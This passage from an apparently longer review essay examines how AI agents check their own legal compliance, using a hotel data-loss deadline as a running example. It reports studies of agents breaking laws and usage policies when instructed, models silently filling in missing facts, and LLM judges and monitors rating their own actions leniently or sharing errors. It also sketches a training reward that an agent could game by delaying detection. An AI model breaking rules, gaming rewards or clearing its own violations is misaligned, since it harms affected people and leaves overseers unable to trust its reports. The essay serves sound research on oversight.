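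One objection to the first study was that nobody had told the models to follow EU law. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* repeated the scenarios with instructions that named the jurisdiction, told the model to obey the law and its developer's usage policy, quoted the relevant provisions and gave examples of the exact violations to avoid. The average pass rate rose from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached about 70 percent, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored above 39 percent.

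The same study found that models also broke their makers' policies, at rates from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. These figures are rougher because people did not correct the AI judges' scores and many of the policies are rules for users rather than for models.

The business in these scenarios orders the agent to obey the law but also gives it an illegal task. One reader pointed out that the title might therefore mislead people into thinking that agents break the law on their own initiative. Another replied that such conflicts are realistic, because a legal department could write the first instruction and a marketing department the second. Both are right, and the study is best read as a test of which instruction agents follow when the two conflict. The agents had the text of the law, so better norm extraction alone would not have prevented most of these violations.

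### Who pays for each kind of error

A false alarm mostly harms the person or company under suspicion. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015, and how many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. A false clearance harms the people whom the rule protects, such as hotel guests who never learn that someone has their passport numbers. It can also harm the company later. Aithos points out that the business using an agent, rather than the maker of the model, is liable for the agent's violations, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover under the AI Act.

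The same error can harm different people depending on the decision. An unemployed worker who wrongly loses benefits suffers at once, while one who wrongly receives them may have to repay the money months later, after spending it.

False alarms also take up investigators' time. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested conventional money-laundering monitoring, which relies on fixed rules and thresholds, and found recall of 78 percent but precision of only 18 percent. For every 100 truly suspicious cases, such a system would catch 78, miss 22 and raise about 355 false alarms.

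How suspicious a case should look before a system flags it depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected costs are:

```
Flagging:   (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
Clearing:   p × cost of a false clearance
```

*Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to money laundering and assumes that a missed violation costs 10 or 25 times as much as a false alarm. At a ratio of 10, flagging has the lower expected cost whenever p, the probability of a violation, exceeds 1/11 (about 9 percent). At a ratio of 25, the cut-off is about 4 percent. The paper presents these ratios as plausible assumptions rather than estimates.

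Whoever sets the ratio also decides whose losses count. A company that checks its own conduct pays for every needless letter to customers, while most of the harm from a missed breach falls on the customers. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* makes such a choice implicitly in its cost formula. The formula counts a tax overstatement at its full amount, because the taxpayer loses that money. It counts an understatement at 20 percent of the shortfall if it is substantial and at nothing if it is small, and it leaves out the government's lost revenue. This makes sense for a firm that prepares tax returns, but a tax authority would want a different formula.

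### When to abstain or escalate

A system can also decline to decide and pass the case to a person. Suppose a false clearance costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and a human review costs half as much as a false alarm. The cheapest policy is then to clear cases with p below 5 percent, flag those above 50 percent and send the rest to a reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the system's probabilities are accurate, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes evidence that a model's stated confidence is unreliable. The same paper points out that when someone else takes over the declined cases, only the combined accuracy matters.

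Models rarely decline to answer when they should. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. It cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing details without saying so 41.1 percent of the time.

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance with help from Colorado's labour department and withheld a critical fact from 56 percent of them. In one case, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, but the account omits whether the worker objected, which the law requires. Four AI systems with access to the law and the official guidance recognized such gaps only 15 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

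Telling the models to defer when information was missing helped, but some then deferred too often. GPT-5.2 recognized 90 percent of incomplete cases, up from 30 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent. Splitting the work into steps produced better results. The first step lists everything the law requires, the second marks which requirements the facts address, and the last reviews the result and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. This method scored 89 percent on both complete and incomplete cases. The test favors this method because the researchers created the gaps by removing facts from complete cases, while real files also contain vague and disputed facts.

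Contradictory facts are a separate problem. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models tax cases in which, for example, a couple files both jointly and separately in the same year. The four models that did best on ordinary cases abstained at most 15 percent of the time and usually gave the answer to the original case. When asked only whether the facts were consistent, the same models noticed 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. Adding this question as a separate step raised abstention on the contradictory cases to between 70 and 83 percent across all six models and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 points. The check can't replace a test for missing facts, though, because the models also reported missing facts in 80 percent of the ordinary cases.

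Another common method is to abstain when two attempts at the same case disagree. It missed most contradictions in Sadowski and Chudziak's test because the models tended to ignore the conflict the same way each time, but it can still catch other errors. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* calculated the average cost of errors and abstentions per return, counting each abstention as $270, the average cost of filing taxes in the United States. People had already translated the tax rules into Prolog, so the models had to translate only the facts of 100 cases.

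| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one attempt | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

Requiring agreement removed a few very expensive errors for GPT-4.1 but nearly doubled the cost for GPT-5, because the three errors it removed had cost nothing under the formula and the five extra abstentions added $13.50 per return. The paper's text gives $15.78 as the cost of the version that requires agreement, but according to its table and the arithmetic, that is the cost of a single attempt.

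Escalation is most useful when the reviewer receives a specific question. Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one, and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the hotel chain, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the 30 days began when the employee left the laptop on the train or when the chain noticed it was gone.

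## When a system judges its own compliance

A lawyer who answers that question can correct the system's reading of the rule. If the system answers it alone, a misreading may never be noticed, because the system uses the same reading to decide what to do and to judge what it did.

Suppose the hotel chain has an AI agent that handles data losses. The agent counts the 30 days from when the chain notices the loss, although a court would count from the loss itself. It could write to the guests as soon as the chain notices the missing laptop, but it calculates the deadline as 19 April and sends the letters on 9 April, nine days after the real deadline. When the chain later asks whether it complied, the agent applies the same reading and reports that it did.

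One misreading caused both the violation and the clearance. The argument has three premises:

1. The system extracts a rule that permits some act the law forbids.
2. The system chooses acts that comply with the extracted rule.
3. The system judges its acts by the same extracted rule.

It follows that if the system performs the forbidden act, it will also clear it.

None of these premises always holds. Many extractions are faithful, and agents sometimes break rules that they have read correctly, as happened in the LARA tests. A system that rereads the law before judging may also reach a different reading, though rereading often changes nothing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, repeated its mistakes in every one of Simpson and colleagues' retests. The argument shows that a favourable verdict is poor evidence that the system read the law correctly, since a system that had misread it would return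 the same verdict. It doesn't show that self-judging systems are usually mistaken.

### Acts, extractions and training

The hotel's agent judges its own act. A wrong judgment affects only one case at a time, and anyone who knows the law and the dates can spot the error.

A system can also verify its own extraction. Suppose a model added "of noticing the loss" because the words seemed implied. If it then checks the extracted rule against the source, it will probably find them implied again. Round-trip checking has this weakness whenever the first translation is wrong, and De Jure's judge may have it too if it misreads the same phrases that the extracting model misread. An error at this stage does more harm than a single wrong clearance, because every later case relies on a rule that now counts as checked.

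The same circularity can arise during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. Suppose a developer rewards the hotel's agent for meeting deadlines, and calculates the reward from the agent's own extracted rule. The agent could earn more by looking for missing laptops only once a month, since the deadline period would start later. Training would then make the forbidden conduct more common, and correcting the stored rule afterwards would not remove the habit. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a similar feedback loop, in which models that learn from their own judgments may get better at satisfying their own preferences without getting better at the task.

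### What a shared misreading costs

In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 1,000 acts, of which 100 break the law. A checker reviews every act and passes all 900 lawful ones. If it catches 80 of the 100 violations, it passes the other 20, so 20 of the 920 acts it passes are unlawful.

Now suppose that 75 of the 100 violations come from a misreading that the checker shares. The checker catches none of those but still catches 80 percent of the other 25, so it catches 20 violations in total and passes 80.

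| | No checker | Independent checker | Checker that shares the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Violations passed | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All acts passed | 1,000 | 920 | 980 |
| Unlawful share of acts passed | 10% | 2.2% | 8.2% |

In general, if a share e of acts is unlawful and the checker catches a share c of those, the unlawful share of the acts that pass is:

```
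e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)
```

The worse checker also makes compliance look higher. It reports that 98 percent of acts complied, while the independent checker reports 92 percent and the true figure is 90 percent. Someone who compared the two reports without knowing the law would choose the less accurate one.

Testing the checkers beforehand might not reveal the difference between them. If the testers planted only careless mistakes, such as letters sent to the wrong address, each checker would catch 80 percent of them. To show the difference, the test would also need to include acts that follow from a misreading.

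### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the checker should reduce the overlap, but probably by less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

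| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

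Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If a reference answer was wrong, two models that both answered correctly would also count as sharing an error. But these explanations matter less to someone relying on a checker, because if every reader misreads a phrase in a statute the same way, a second reader adds little protection.

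Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers that they had missed. In compliance checking, the first mistake is a false clearance, and the second is a false alarm about a system that is more accurate about the law than its judge.

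Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism more carefully. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so they used a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
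```

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Nine judges then marked written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent to 41). The link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. It was generally weaker for the larger judges.

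These models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in current ones. The study compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and produce no text. The models judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Decision models might be expected to go wrong in different places from LLMs because they work so differently.

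The researchers checked how the LLM judges had answered the 84 cases in which a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong answer. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96 percent) repeated Jev's error. If the judges' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50 percent would have done so. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 87 percent, compared with an expected 48 percent. More expensive LLM judges also repeated most of the errors.

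Many of these "errors" are debatable. Most of Jev's were on texts that the human raters disagreed about. Choosing the most confident errors also selects texts where the wrong answer looks obvious, which should increase agreement. But across all of Jev's errors on the graded scales, the LLM judges still repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the dataset. None of these three studies tested readings of statutes, so a compliance officer can't use them to estimate what share of misreadings two models have in common. But given their results, it is unsafe to assume that a second model's errors are independent of the first's.

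### Leniency towards one's own work

A model may also judge its own work too leniently. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with their sources hidden. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed the same answers. This comparison holds answer quality constant, but it doesn't show which judge was right.

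To know the correct verdicts in advance, Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a certain test. They then counted how often each judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. The ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge and seldom passed other models' bad code. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for one Gemma model. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own work.

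Neither result distinguishes leniency from an error repeated in both writing and judging. If GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when it wrote the code, it would probably make the same mistake when judging the code, and would pass it even without favouritism.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated leniency by keeping the model and the action the same and changing only the presentation. In the neutral version, a user shows the model an action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the second, the action appears in the model's own previous message and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response. The researchers compared ratings from ten models on tasks that included fixing software, judging the security of code and using computer tools.

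The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. The clearest measurements come from software fixes, where tests showed which ones worked. The measure was the chance that a working fix would receive a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. It was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same response. GPT-5's ratings rose mainly for the faulty fixes.

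Some other changes were larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was presented as its own. A few risk ratings for harmful actions dropped from 9 or 10 out of 10 to zero. Letting models reason more had no consistent effect.

Ratings in new conversations usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. The leniency depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the two lenient formats, the score stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor only on other systems' actions would therefore wrongly conclude that the format was harmless.

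The score of 0.99 also counts against an extreme version of the circularity argument. In a new conversation, GPT-5 could nearly always tell its own failed fixes from its successful ones, so it did not just repeat the mistake that caused each failure. But the tasks were short and involved code rather than law. A new conversation removes the cue that makes the model lenient, but if the model misreads "within 30 days" the same way every time, it will still judge the late letters compliant.

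### A compliance agent that rewrites what it rejects

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes ComplianceAgent, a system that assesses whether a text conforms to thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal documents. A single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, summarizes the law, scores the text, rewrites it if necessary and then scores its own rewrite.

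The software splits the thirteen documents into 847 passages. At startup, it retrieves the three passages that best match the question "what are the key points of this document?", and the model summarizes them. The model receives that same summary with every text it scores, whether the text is about privacy or trade. If the relevant provision is not in the summary, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

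If a text scores 0.80 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives its own explanation of what was wrong and rewrites the text, stopping when the score exceeds 0.80 or after three rewrites. The same model therefore identifies the fault, corrects it and decides whether the correction worked. If it misreads a deadline, it could make a correct privacy notice incorrect and then pass it. The loop also changes only the document, so a notice that promises to tell customers within 30 days can score highly even if the company never tells them.

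One of the two kinds of outside evidence in the design is a test on fifteen short texts that the researchers labelled. The system classified all of them correctly, scoring the five conforming texts at 0.90 or above and the ten others at 0.05 or below. A language model had generated the texts, and most of the violations were blatant. In one, a government bans all exports of medicine, including essential medicines for civilians. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault point out that a model might recognize such cases without consulting the law, and that a perfect result on fifteen texts is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80 percent. They tested only the scoring, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rewriting makes texts more lawful or merely raises their scores.

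The other is a human reviewer, who receives a case after three rewrites have failed to produce a passing score. The reviewer therefore sees only texts that the model keeps rejecting. A text that the model wrongly accepts passes on the first attempt, so the reviewer never sees the errors that a shared misreading would cause.

When a text fails at first, the system also produces a compliance label that lists its sources. The software scores the text using only the general summary, then retrieves the source excerpts for the label. A reader could easily mistake these excerpts for the basis of the score.

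### Verified law as a training reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a more ambitious design and allow more outside evidence. A language model would translate laws into a formal language based on Catala, which French officials have used for tax law. A small separate program, the kernel, would then check that each translation is well-formed code, search it for gaps and conflicts, and use a solver to test whether certain statements, such as "the tax is never negative", hold for every possible input.

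The results would determine the reward used in training. A well-formed translation would receive the full reward if it passed a set of tests and part of the reward if it failed some of them, while a malformed translation would receive nothing. The model would produce several translations of each provision, and training would favour those that scored above the group's average.

Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game this reward in the relevant sense, because the kernel never certifies something it cannot prove. This is an advantage over a reward from an LLM judge, which a model can learn to game. But the proof starts from the formalization, and Heydari and Leowald concede that the kernel can't detect a wrong one. In their example of German deadlines, the kernel proves that the deadline never falls before the event that starts the period. This is true of the data-loss rule whether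 the period starts when the loss occurs or when the company notices it, so both readings would pass.

Only evidence from outside the model can expose such an error, and the proposal includes several sources of it. Training would begin with laws that experts had formalized. The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples, so a commentary that discussed a loss discovered weeks later could distinguish the two readings. Experts could also review the code beside the text of the statute. Another suggestion is to generate hundreds of thousands of further test inputs automatically, but these wouldn't come with correct answers, so they would be more useful for finding crashes and contradictions than misreadings.

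The training procedure may fail to send some misreadings to the experts. It would send them provisions on which the model's attempts had mixed or uncertain results, and would discard groups in which every attempt passed. If every attempt counted the 30 days from the day of noticing, and no test covered that choice, all of them would pass and no expert would see them at this step. A mistaken formalization could later enter the collection of verified law and be used to train the next model. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared the design with other systems, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

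### The maxim against judging one's own cause

An old legal maxim holds that no one should be a judge in their own cause. The usual reasons are that people with something to gain tend to favour themselves, and that the public would have reason to distrust even a fair verdict from them. A language model has no financial stake in its verdict, so the first reason applies only loosely, although the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured can have the same effect as self-interest. The concern about public distrust applies fully when the company that runs the agent would pay the fine.

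The maxim does little to prevent misreadings. A judge with no stake in a case can still misread a statute, and a replacement with the same training may misread it in the same way. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules is more relevant to this problem, and *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) applies it to AI.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a child learns to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding 2. The child does well until the teacher asks for the series from 1000, and then answers 1000, 1004, 1008. When the teacher says to do the same as before, the child replies that this is the same. The child understood the rule as adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, which is consistent with all the earlier answers.

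People can be mistaken about whether they are following a rule, so thinking that one follows a rule is not the same as following it. The child is mistaken because other people who use the rule apply it differently. The hotel's agent is mistaken in the same way, though its verdicts differ from the court's only when the chain notices a loss after the day it happens. Asking the agent again shows which rule it has been using, but not whether that is the rule in the statute. Seo and Thorson add that writing the intended rule as a computer program doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to establish that the program expresses the rule correctly.

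One objection to this is that if a reading needs an outside check, the checker's reading needs one too, and so on without end. Lawyers, judges and regulators interpret rules with the help of other rules, and Seo and Thorson themselves write that "it is rules all the way down". On this view, all interpretation is circular, so a machine that checks itself is in no worse a position than a court.

Some checks are better than others despite the regress. The agent's review could not expose its misreading, because the review used that misreading as its standard. A court reads the law independently, so its reading can conflict with the agent's. Unlike the agent, a court also has the authority to settle what the law requires of the hotel chain, unless a higher court overturns its ruling. The objection is stronger in ethics, where there may be no agreed community whose judgment decides whether someone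 has followed a rule correctly. An outside reader can still reveal a disagreement there but may have no authority to resolve it.

Self-review can still catch the many mistakes that are not misreadings. The agent might overlook half the guests or enter the wrong year, and its own reading of the rule is accurate enough to identify both as violations. GPT-5's ratings separated good fixes from bad ones far better than chance, even in the format that made it most lenient. In the tests with contradictory tax returns, models noticed most contradictions when asked about them separately. Self-review is therefore worth running, and a violation it reports deserves attention, but a pass is much weaker evidence. In the numerical example, a pass from the checker with the shared misreading raises the chance that an act was lawful only from 90 to 91.8 percent.

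### What the halting problem does and does not show

Some researchers argue that compliance checking also has a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* (Brennan, 2023) similarly concludes that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every AI system and every permitted input, whether the system will conform to an ethical norm.

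Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give an informal version of the proof. Suppose someone had a perfect verifier that could examine any system's code and report whether the system would always comply:

1. Build a system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the system's own code.
2. If the verifier reports "compliant", the system breaks the norm.
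3. If the verifier reports "not compliant", the system obeys the norm in every case.

The verifier is wrong about this system whatever it reports, so a perfect verifier can't exist. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves a similar result for robots that interact with one another. Under the paper's assumptions, which include robots that can read some of each other's internal state, no deterministic checker can establish from the programs alone whether every robot will always obey a given set of laws.

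These results concern every possible system and all of its future behaviour. It is still possible to check whether the hotel chain sent its letters on time, using a calendar and the right start date, and to prove things about particular systems. Melo and colleagues show that compliance becomes decidable for a system that always stops and accepts only inputs of limited size, because one could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many to test. A prompt of just 40 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2^320 possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering with a judge function, which examines each output as the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. An agent that keeps calling a model in a loop might never stop, so it would also need a limit on its number of steps.

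The proof applies to outside judges as much as to a system that checks itself, so it gives no reason to prefer outside judges. It also assumes that someone has already stated the norm correctly, which is the step that fails in the circularity argument. The filter depends on the same assumption, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main difficulty. If that function counted the 30 days from the day the chain noticed the loss, the filter would let the late letters through even though it was working as designed.

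## Checks that do not depend on the system being judged

The hotel agent mistakenly counted the 30 days from the day the chain noticed the loss. To catch this, a checker must be able to reach the court's answer when the agent does not, and its chances of doing so depend on how much it has in common with the agent.

### Five things a checker can share

Any of the following links can carry the agent's misreading into the check.

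| What they share | How the misreading survives | How to break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same model misreads "within 30 days" again | Use another model, a program or a person |
| Training data | Models from different companies learned from laws that count from discovery, and expect the same here | Ask a lawyer, or look for rulings on this statute |
| Prompt | The checker's instructions contain the agent's summary of the rule | Give the checker the statute instead |
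| Reading of the norm | A lawyer reviews the letters using the chain's own manual, which counts from discovery | Ask a lawyer who has not seen the manual |
| Reference answers | The developer calculated the test answers with the agent's extracted rule | Take answers from rulings or a regulator's worked examples |

Changing the model is the easiest fix, but it can leave the other four links in place. If the chain buys a checker from another company but keeps the old prompt, which wrongly gives the deadline as "30 days from noticing the loss", even a perfect model would clear the late letters because it would follow the prompt.

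Adding more models doesn't help much either, because their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Comparing a rule with its source is a similar task. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

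```
independent votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)
                  = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
                  ≈ 2.2
```

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases. But people disagreed about many of these pairs too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers.

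Reference answers from outside the system, such as the tax returns that Bock and colleagues collected, remove the last dependency listed in the table. People also make mistakes in such answers, as in the tables of unemployment law, but their mistakes are less likely to match the system's.

### Several defensible decisions under one rule

Human answers are a poor standard when a rule allows more than one decision. For example, AskReddit, a Reddit community, has a rule against questions seeking professional advice. Suppose someone posts "Doctors, which symptom should nobody ignore?" One moderator could remove this as a request for medical advice, while another could approve it because the person wants a general discussion. A test that accepts only one of these decisions will mark a system wrong for making the other.

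In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, propose checking whether the written rules support a decision. They studied more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model, none of which affected live posts. A second model, the auditor, received each post, Reddit's general rules, the community's own rules, a record of precedents, and the proposed decision to remove or approve the post.

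The auditor had to set out its reasoning and cite a rule before giving a verdict. It also had to state whether the same rules could support the opposite decision. Finally, it assigned one of three levels, illustrated here with invented posts:

| Level | Meaning | Example under the rule on professional advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | A rule clearly authorizes the decision | Removing "How much ibuprofen should I take for my back?" |
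| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it | Removing "Doctors, which symptom should nobody ignore?" |
| Indefensible | No rule supports it | Removing "What is your favourite film?" |

The defensibility index is the share of decisions at either of the two defensible levels. The ambiguity index is the share where the auditor thinks the rules could also support the opposite decision. The researchers report both for a random sample and for a "balanced" sample with more contested cases.

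| Measure | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Balanced sample (19,899 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against human decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Defensible share of posts that the model approved and people removed | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the human one but were indefensible | About 6% | 5.8% |

O'Herlihy and Català emphasize the gap of 33 to 46.6 points between F1 and the defensibility index. This exaggerates the difference, because F1 leaves out posts that both the model and people approved, while the index includes them. In the balanced sample, the model and people agreed on 66 percent of decisions (they disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899), and the index is about 21 points higher than that.

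The auditor judged 5,449 of the 6,760 disagreements defensible. In some of these, a moderator had applied an unwritten norm, and in others the rules allowed either decision. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model and a moderator can agree on a decision that no rule supports (last row of the table).

Fewer decisions were ambiguous when the rules were more detailed. The same auditor reviewed 37,286 AskReddit decisions three times, and only the amount of detail in the rules changed between reviews.

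| Version of the rules | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions. Ambiguity fell mainly for removals, from 32.0 to 10.2 percent, because a removal needs a rule that authorizes it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. In norm extraction, reducing a provision to its headline can likewise lose detail and make a settled case look open.

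A decision can be defensible and still be unlawful. Counting the 30 days from the day the loss was noticed is a plausible reading of the data-loss rule, so this method might well pass the hotel chain's late letters. But a court that counted from the day of the loss would find a breach. In legal compliance, a case judged "plausibly defensible" should go to a lawyer instead of counting as a pass.

### Four answers to the charge of circularity

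A language model produced all these defensibility scores, so they might reflect the auditor's preferences more than the rules. In the balanced sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and audited them. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that using one model for both jobs can inflate their stability score, which they calculate from the probabilities behind the auditor's answers. They leave tests with a different auditor to future work, but give four reasons to think the method isn't circular.

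An auditor that favoured the system would accept more of its decisions and so raise the defensibility index. We should therefore expect a high index from a biased auditor as well as from a good system. The paper gets this backwards when it argues that such bias would have made the index low, whereas it is high.

In another, more informative experiment in the paper, the researchers reversed the decision in 123 cases. The auditor's score, combined with a program that compared the cited rule with the rulebook, caught 115 of them, so the auditor doesn't accept everything. But an auditor that shared the system's misreading would also reject the reversed decisions, so this experiment can't establish independence either.

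The two checks did worse on 77 decisions with faulty justifications. The paper reports that they caught 54, but its failure analysis lists 39 that they missed, which would leave only 38 caught. The missed decisions cited real rules but stretched their meaning, and all 39 approved posts that should have been removed.

The most external evidence comes from a survey in which 121 people rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases, without the auditor's involvement. Their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the auditor's stability score, which is good evidence that people and the auditor tend to rank cases in a similar order. With only 30 cases, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Having more respondents makes each case's rating more precise but doesn't add cases. A correlation also does not reflect the overall level of the ratings, so if people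 were consistently stricter than the auditor, it could still be 0.66 and the true share of defensible decisions could be well below 92 percent.

In the AskReddit experiment, ambiguity fell by 10.8 points when the detail of the rules changed. That should not have happened if the auditor expressed only its own preferences, so the auditor responds to the text. It could still misread the text in the system's favour, just as De Jure's judge could give lower scores to looser laws and still miss a wrong rule.

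Finally, cases that the auditor labels ambiguous have less stable scores when it repeats the audit. O'Herlihy and Català treat the labels and the score stability as two separate measures that confirm each other, but both come from the same model. The agreement between them shows that the auditor is consistent, but it could still be wrong in the same way each time.

One proposal would let the system act alone only in communities with a defensibility index of at least 90 percent and an ambiguity index of at most 15 percent. This would cover 78.6 percent of decisions, of which 2.72 percent would be indefensible, compared with 5.66 percent overall. (The reported reduction is 64.9 percent, but the two rates imply 52 percent.) Because the auditor supplies every figure in the calculation, a community could qualify because the auditor and the system share a misreading. Asking its moderators to judge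 a random sample of decisions, without seeing the audit, would be a better test.

### Models propose, rules decide

A rule engine, a program that applies formal rules to facts, can make the final decision instead of the model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine the two. In one, called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", a model suggests an action, and the rules allow it, refuse it with a reason or narrow the options.

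In one example, an assistant has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. It may look up the requirements and report back, but it may not send her an offer of admission. If the model proposes sending one, a rule blocks it and the next prompt includes the reason. If the model proposes finishing, the rules treat the task as complete only when a record shows that the lookup succeeded. The program stops after four steps.

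The same approach applies to facts. When a model reads a contract, it must support each statement with a quotation that a program can find in the contract. A rule then accepts the statement only if that type of document can establish the fact. The model's confidence doesn't count as evidence. For the hotel chain, a rule could require a quotation from the device register to establish that a laptop was encrypted, and reject one from the employee's email.

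Like a solver, a rule engine is only as reliable as the rules it receives. In another of the thirteen patterns, a model drafts the rules, a program tests them on cases hidden from the model, and a person decides whether to adopt the rules. Handschuh and colleagues concede that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in situations the cases don't cover.

### Checks that fail by design

Handschuh and colleagues also name several designs that look like checks but provide little protection. In a "self-judge", the model that wrote an answer also judges it, or a closely related model judges it with the same prompt. The hotel's agent does this when it reviews its own deadline.

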